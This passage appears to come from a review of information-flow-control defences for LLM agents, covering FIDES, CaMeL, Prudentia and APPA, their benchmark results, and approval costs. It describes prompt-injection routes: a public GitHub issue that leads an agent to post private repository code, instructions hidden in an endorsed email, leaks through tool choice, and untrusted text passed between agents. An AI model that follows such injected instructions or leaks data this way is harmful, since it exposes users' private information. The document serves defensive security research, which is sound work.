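Even with correct labels, FIDES doesn't guarantee that secrets have no effect on what outsiders see. Suppose an agent reads a confidential memo about whether an office will close, then calls either `open_bookings` or `close_bookings`. Neither call takes arguments, and the result appears on a public page. An outsider who sees that bookings have closed learns one bit about the memo, even though the agent sent none of its text. Security researchers call this an implicit flow.

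Costa and colleagues prove a weaker property, explicit secrecy. Let *d*₁ and *d*₂ be two collections of data that differ only in their secrets, written *d*₁ =_L *d*₂, and let *g* be the combined effect of the tool calls in a particular run. Explicit secrecy requires that

if *d*₁ =_L *d*₂, then *g*(*d*₁) =_L *g*(*d*₂).

The run that closes bookings satisfies this, because `close_bookings` has the same public effect whatever the memo contains. A different memo would have led the agent to call `open_bookings` instead, but the definition applies the same calls to both collections. Non-interference would also cover the agent's choice between the two calls.

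The group decided against non-interference because it would essentially forbid an agent to call any tool that might change publicly visible data after calling one that might read a secret. After opening one confidential email, an agent could hardly do anything in public. That is a good reason to accept a leak of one bit, but an agent makes many choices, and an observer can combine what they reveal. The proof also assumes that the model is deterministic, whereas real models usually generate text with some randomness.

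Garby and colleagues object that explicit secrecy is weakest in systems where data can become instructions, since a leak through the agent's choices can then be efficient. They add that exceptions for narrow answers are hard to audit, because a reviewer who sees FIDES let a value through can't tell a harmless exception from a leak. CaMeL tracks some implicit flows, but Garby and colleagues found that it can miss a secret's influence when the program skips a branch. Peters-Gill and colleagues acknowledge that their extension of CaMeL inherits this flaw.

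As an alternative, Garby and colleagues designed the LLMbda calculus, a small programming language for agents in which every value has a label. They gave a computer-checked proof that its programs satisfy a form of non-interference that accounts for randomness but not for what an observer learns when a program fails to finish. Their agent completed 75% of runs on AgentDojo's 16 banking tasks with GPT-5.2, twice the rate of CaMeL with its policies on. Across three models, it resisted attack in all but two of 1,296 attacked runs.

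So a stronger guarantee doesn't have to make an agent useless. But this agent's plan can also endorse untrusted data, which means deliberately marking it as trusted, and both successful attacks relied on this exception. When the researchers removed it, task completion with Qwen3.7-plus fell from 75% to 62.5%. Sixteen banking tasks are also too few to show how much non-interference would limit an agent that handles a company's email and chat.

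### Does FIDES leave enforcement to the model?

In the published FIDES algorithm, the planning loop's code performs the policy check. A confused model can choose the wrong tool or inspect a variable it should have left alone, but it can't skip the check or change a label. Shim, Karim and colleagues (2026) claim otherwise in *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow*, saying that the language model performs all of FIDES's policy enforcement. They didn't include FIDES in their experiments, partly because they considered its purpose different from theirs.

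Their choice of adversary raises a better objection. They consider outsiders who talk to an agent to get someone else's private information, whereas Costa and colleagues trust the user. If a company let strangers query a FIDES agent and kept the default labels, the agent would treat their requests as trusted. By default, the loop also doesn't check replies to the user, because Costa and colleagues consider them inconsequential. The design allows other labels on user messages and checks on every action, including replies, and a public agent would need both.

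Trusting the user can also be unsafe when the "user" is another agent. Peters-Gill and colleagues found that several CaMeL agents, each secure by itself, could be insecure together when one passed untrusted text to another as part of its instructions. On average, 0.2% of attacks succeeded this way, compared with 12.9% without CaMeL. None succeeded when the agents had to pass untrusted values separately from instructions, with their labels attached. A group of FIDES agents would need a similar rule, since an agent that labels every incoming request as trusted would discard the previous agent's record of where the text came from.

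## What do the guarantees cost, and are they in use?

When Kolluri and colleagues tested agents with GPT-4o, FIDES completed 50% of AgentDojo's tasks without human approval, while a basic agent that could take any action completed 72%. This supports the objection that fixed rules make agents less useful. The group replies that such comparisons treat the basic agent as if somebody were always there to approve its actions, while the protected agent has to work alone, so any task that needs a blocked action counts as a failure.

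In real products, a person is often available to approve an agent's actions. GitHub Copilot Chat in the Visual Studio Code editor, for example, uses read-only tools by itself but needs the user's approval for other calls. Labels can show that some of these requests are unnecessary, either because the agent has read nothing untrusted or because everyone who would receive the data may already read it. The group therefore measures how often an agent needs human approval.

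### Counting approvals

Let *v*(τ) be the number of tool calls in a run τ that need approval. For an agent with labels, these are the calls that fail the policy check. For an agent without labels, they are all the consequential calls. The two measures are:

human-in-the-loop load = the sum of *v*(τ) over all completed tasks

TCR@*k* = the share of all tasks that the agent completes with *v*(τ) ≤ *k*

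TCR stands for task completion rate. Suppose an agent attempts five tasks. It completes two without approval, one with one approval and one with four, and it fails the fifth after six blocked calls. Its load is 0 + 0 + 1 + 4 = 5, because the failed task doesn't count. TCR@0 is 40%, TCR@1 is 60% and TCR@4 is 80%. Allowing more than four approvals doesn't raise the rate, so TCR@∞, the ordinary completion rate, is also 80%.

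In these terms, earlier studies compared the TCR@0 of protected agents with the TCR@∞ of unprotected ones.

### Prudentia plans around the rules

FIDES's model plans without seeing the policies, so it may reveal an untrusted email and then be blocked from sending a message. Kolluri and colleagues built Prudentia, an agent on top of FIDES, to avoid this problem. Its tool descriptions state which policy applies to each tool, and the agent tracks its context label. Before revealing hidden text, it is supposed to call a `plan` tool, explain why it needs the text and list the tool calls it intends to make afterwards.

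Prudentia can also ask the user to endorse the text. Suppose a user asks an agent to carry out a ten-item to-do list from an untrusted email, and each item needs a consequential action. Without an endorsement, reading the email makes the agent's context untrusted, so the user has to approve ten calls. If the user endorses the email first, the context stays trusted and the agent can do all ten without asking again.

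Asking for endorsement isn't always worthwhile. In one test, the user wanted a summary of the day's appointments and a password-reset link from an email. Prudentia only had to report back, so it revealed the untrusted text without asking for endorsement and finished with no approvals. The group left out an equivalent option for declassifying private data because whether sharing is appropriate depends heavily on the situation. The user instead approves each call that would share private data separately.

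All this changes how the model plans, but not FIDES's checks. A bad plan can mean more approval requests for the user, but it can't bypass a check. A bad endorsement is more dangerous. If an attacker has added an eleventh item to the to-do email and the user overlooks it, the agent may carry it out along with the others. With separate approvals, the user would be asked about the harmful call on its own, although someone who has just clicked "approve" ten times may well do so again.

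### How many approvals did it save?

Kolluri and colleagues ran four agents on AgentDojo with the policies from the original FIDES test, and averaged five runs.

| Model | Agent | Completed without approval (TCR@0) | Completed with unlimited approvals (TCR@∞) | Total approvals (load) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | Basic | 24.3% | 62.5% | 48.2 |
| o3-mini | Basic with labels | 35.5% | 62.5% | 32.4 |
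| o3-mini | FIDES | 50.1% | 64.3% | 18.8 |
| o3-mini | Prudentia | 59.1% | 69.8% | 16.4 |
| o4-mini | Basic | 32.8% | 70.1% | 48.6 |
| o4-mini | Basic with labels | 42.5% | 70.1% | 34.6 |
| o4-mini | FIDES | 53.2% | 75.7% | 36.8 |
| o4-mini | Prudentia | 59.4% | 73.2% | 19.2 |
| GPT-5 | Basic | 35.1% | 72.3% | 52.0 |
| GPT-5 | Basic with labels | 43.4% | 72.3% | 40.4 |
| GPT-5 | FIDES | 57.1% | 78.9% | 41.3 |
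| GPT-5 | Prudentia | 72.7% | 80.0% | 7.3 |

Going from "basic" to "basic with labels" doesn't require better planning. With o3-mini, adding labels alone cut approvals by about a third without changing how many tasks the agent could complete.

The GPT-5 results are the best answer to the objection. Prudentia completed 72.7% of tasks with no approvals, about as many as the basic agent completed with unlimited approvals. When approvals were allowed, Prudentia needed about one for every ten tasks it completed, while the basic agent needed about three for every four. FIDES completed more tasks than the basic agent with labels but needed about as many approvals, so the large reduction in approvals came from what Prudentia added.

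The gain depends on the model. With o4-mini, Prudentia needed just over half as many approvals as FIDES but completed slightly fewer tasks, a difference well within the variation between runs. With GPT-4o, which isn't a reasoning model, Prudentia completed 42.5% of tasks without approvals, compared with 50.3% for FIDES. The extra choices seem to have hurt GPT-4o's performance.

Prudentia also costs more to run. With GPT-4o, a task cost an average of 3.9 to 6.3 cents, depending on the environment, compared with 0.4 to 1.1 cents for the basic agent with labels. The group hadn't tried to reduce this cost. A few cents is probably worth less than the time a person spends on an approval, but the difference could still matter to a company that runs millions of small tasks.

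### What would a real user add?

No people took part in these experiments. In runs without attacks, the group counted the calls that would have needed approval and assumed that a person would allow them. In attacks, it assumed that the person would recognise and stop a malicious call. The results therefore measure how often Prudentia would interrupt someone, but not whether fewer interruptions lead to better decisions.

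The load also undercounts interruptions because it leaves out failed tasks. Kolluri and colleagues report that in most failed runs the agent kept trying actions that the policy blocked. They argue, plausibly, that a person would soon notice and stop it, but that person would already have seen several requests. An agent can also lower its load by failing the tasks that need the most approvals, so the load is meaningful only alongside the completion rate.

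Some approvals have nothing to do with attacks. A bank may require a signature for large transfers, and a user may want to check a payment in case the model has misread the amount. Kolluri and colleagues say that information-flow control can replace approvals only where their purpose is security. An organisation that requires approvals for other reasons will see a smaller reduction in them than the table suggests.

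### A perfect score on easy tasks

The group also tested Prudentia on WASP, a benchmark for agents that use a web browser. WASP simulates Reddit and the code-sharing site GitLab, and pairs each of 21 attacker goals with two ordinary tasks, upvoting a post and commenting on one. Each goal appears in two forms, as instructions in the text of the page or behind a link, which gives 84 cases.

Depending on the model, attacks diverted the basic agent in 15% to 29% of the GitLab cases and 36% to 61% of the Reddit cases. The basic agent also needed an average of one to nearly four approvals per task, because clicking and typing count as consequential actions. With Prudentia, no attacks succeeded and no approvals were needed for any of the four models. Prudentia's completion rate was higher than the basic agent's in seven of the eight comparisons and equal in the other, since the planted instructions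 no longer confused the model.

However, neither task requires the agent to read anything a stranger wrote. Prudentia can hide every post and still find the upvote button, which the test labels as trusted. A request such as "answer the most useful comment" would force it to process untrusted text, but WASP doesn't test that. FIDES should do about as well on these two tasks, as Kolluri and colleagues acknowledge.

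### A public issue that asks for private code

The first software to use these ideas is for programmers. Much of it relies on the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way of connecting agents to outside tools. An MCP server is a program that offers a set of tools that any compatible agent can call. According to GitHub (2026), the GitHub MCP server lets agents read code repositories and manage issues, the posts in which people report bugs or request changes.

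In Microsoft's example, Sofia opens an issue in a company's public repository. It asks for information from a private repository, `contoso/core`, and wants the answer as a public comment. Alex, an employee with access to both repositories, tells an agent to deal with the issue. Researchers had demonstrated an attack of this kind about a year earlier. With labels, it goes as follows:

| Step | Label of the new data | Context afterwards |
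|---|---|---|
| Alex makes the request | trusted, public | trusted, public |
| The agent reads Sofia's issue | untrusted, public | untrusted, public |
| The agent reads `contoso/core` | trusted, private | untrusted, private |
| The agent tries to post a public comment | – | the policy engine blocks the call |

The agent may read the private repository even if Sofia's text prompted it to, because reading alone reveals nothing to her. It is blocked when it tries to post publicly from a context that is both untrusted and private. If the agent had used only public repositories, it could have answered Sofia without asking Alex.

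A policy can also prompt the user instead of blocking. Microsoft's sample policy for messages in Teams, its workplace chat program, allows a message if the context is trusted or if every member of the channel may read the content, which the policy engine checks by looking up the current members. Otherwise, it prompts the user with a list of the people who would newly gain access, which is more useful than asking "Allow this tool?"

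SiliconANGLE's *‘GitLost’ vulnerability let GitHub’s AI workflows leak private repositories* (July 2026) reported that the security company Noma had used a single crafted issue in a public repository to extract private code through GitHub Agentic Workflows, a feature for automating work on repositories. Expert Insights' *Researchers Trick Misconfigured GitHub AI Agent Into Leaking a Private Repo* (2026) describes the attacked workflow as misconfigured, so the result doesn't show that every workflow was vulnerable.

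Microsoft had said that Agentic Workflows makes similar labelling choices to enforce information-flow control, but GitHub Next's *Control what your agentic workflows see with integrity filtering* describes a system that enforces only the integrity half. It hides content written by anyone below a chosen level of trust. It also tracks private data, but doesn't yet stop the agent from sending it elsewhere. A strict setting would hide a stranger's issue from the agent. An agent that sorts strangers' issues can't use that setting, and it most needs the missing confidentiality check.

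### What can developers use?

Microsoft and GitHub have put parts of the method into three products. The GitHub MCP server can attach labels to its results if a developer switches the feature on. The server puts the labels in a field that MCP reserves for extra information, so agents that don't support them can ignore them.

GitHub Copilot CLI, a coding agent that runs in a terminal, has an experimental mode that keeps a context label and checks tool calls against it. As of June 2026, the mode enforced policies only for selected tools from the GitHub MCP server and didn't support other MCP servers. The check would miss a leak through any other tool. Microsoft doesn't describe this mode as hiding untrusted data, so it resembles the basic agent with labels more than FIDES.

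The most complete version is a security module for Microsoft Agent Framework, a toolkit for building agents. Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) announced it in May. The module implements FIDES's variables, quarantined model and policy checks. Developers can set it to block a forbidden call or ask for approval. Microsoft's documentation lists the module as experimental and available only in Python. The documentation also describes a trial mode that tracks labels without blocking anything, which would let a company check its labels before turning on blocking.

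Developers can therefore try the method today, but they have to enable it themselves. Microsoft's two announcements give no usage figures or results from deployed agents, so the evidence on costs still comes from benchmarks.

### Who assigns the labels?

Outside a benchmark, a company has to decide how to label the data from every tool. For MCP servers that don't supply labels, Microsoft offers a gateway program that sits between the agent and the server and adds them. To set it up, a developer has to describe the structure of each tool's output, write a function that computes the output's labels, and write or choose a policy. That is manageable for ten tools but laborious for several hundred, especially if their owners keep changing them.

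MCP already has short descriptions that could save some of this work by marking a tool as read-only, as destructive, or as one that deals with the outside world. For instance, an agent could always allow a read-only tool that stays within a closed system and ask before using a destructive one. But the server's author writes these descriptions, and according to the standard's own blog (Model Context Protocol, 2026), agents must treat them as untrusted hints by default. In March 2026, a proposal to add descriptions of trust and sensitivity was still a draft.

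Forgotten labels are another risk. Microsoft's announcement says the Agent Framework module treats a tool without a label as trusted and public, which would let an injection through. Microsoft's documentation gives the default as untrusted and public and describes this as failing closed, but that is true only for integrity. If a developer forgets to label a tool that reads salary records, the module will still treat the salaries as public.

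Even when every tool has a label, the labels may be too coarse. Microsoft says that the GitHub server labels files and issues from private repositories as trusted. However, a private repository can contain code copied from the internet or a bug report pasted from a customer's email, and either could hide an injection. According to pkg.go.dev's *ifc* (2026), the server's code in mid-May always labelled issue text as untrusted, even in private repositories. It still labelled private files as trusted, on the grounds that only collaborators can change them, but a collaborator can add a file that someone else wrote.

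Agentic Workflows shows how a company could reduce the effort by using decisions that people already make. According to GitHub Next, it bases trust on an author's role in the project and on whether a maintainer has merged a change. A project can also let maintainers endorse a stranger's comment with a thumbs-up, which another maintainer can override with a thumbs-down. Endorsing a comment this way takes little effort, but maintainers would have to remember that a friendly thumbs-up can also let an agent read the comment.

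### Recovering from a blocked action

Reading one untrusted page can get an agent's actions blocked for the rest of a long job. In *APPA*, Kravchenko, Liventsev and colleagues (2026) try to let the agent recover. When their system blocks a call, it lists permitted ways to proceed, such as completing a required step, getting approval for that exact call, or passing the data through a trusted filter that removes secrets.

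It can also read the untrusted page in a temporary copy of the conversation that returns only values in a fixed form, such as a ticket number and a severity level. If the developer has decided to trust values of that form, the main conversation keeps its label. An attacker can still make the copy return a false severity level, the same weakness FIDES has with narrow answers.

On 20 simulated office jobs, APPA completed 87% to 91% of runs, and none of the 600 runs ended in a successful attack. Two FIDES configurations completed 36% to 46%, with attack success rates of 26% to 35%. The comparison is less damaging to FIDES than it looks, because Kravchenko and colleagues configured FIDES themselves, and its policies left out several rules that the jobs tested, such as sending something exactly once or only to a particular recipient.

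Their tests of APPA with parts removed are more informative, because the model and jobs stayed the same. With GPT-5.6 Luna, the completion rate fell from 88% to 35% without the list of remedies and to 56.5% without temporary copies, but no attacks succeeded in either case. Blocking alone kept the agent safe, but the agent needed a way to continue after a block to be useful.

Kravchenko and colleagues left out AgentDojo partly because its tasks are short and usually end soon after the agent reads something. An agent that works for hours has many more chances to read something untrusted and then need to take a consequential action. AgentDojo results, including Prudentia's, may therefore understate how much labels hinder agents and how much planning around them helps.

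### What exactly did the user approve?

In *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, Zhou and Zhang (2026) survey this field and treat Prudentia and APPA as two ways of continuing after a restriction blocks progress. They point out that a correct rule gives no protection if it relies on a wrong description of a tool. For example, an update could make a tool forward its data to an outside company, which would make its old policy unsafe even if the tool's name and arguments stayed the same.

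They also question how much a narrow answer can justify. "Is this draft approved for external release?" needs only a yes or no, yet the answer can determine whether confidential data leaves a company. Limiting the answer's length doesn't establish that its source had the authority to give it.

They consider repeated approvals an open problem and suggest letting one approval cover several related calls within explicit limits. Endorsing an email in Prudentia already avoids repeated requests, but the agent may then use that email to justify any action that requires a trusted context. A narrower endorsement could let the user trust the email as a source of calendar events without letting it trigger a payment.
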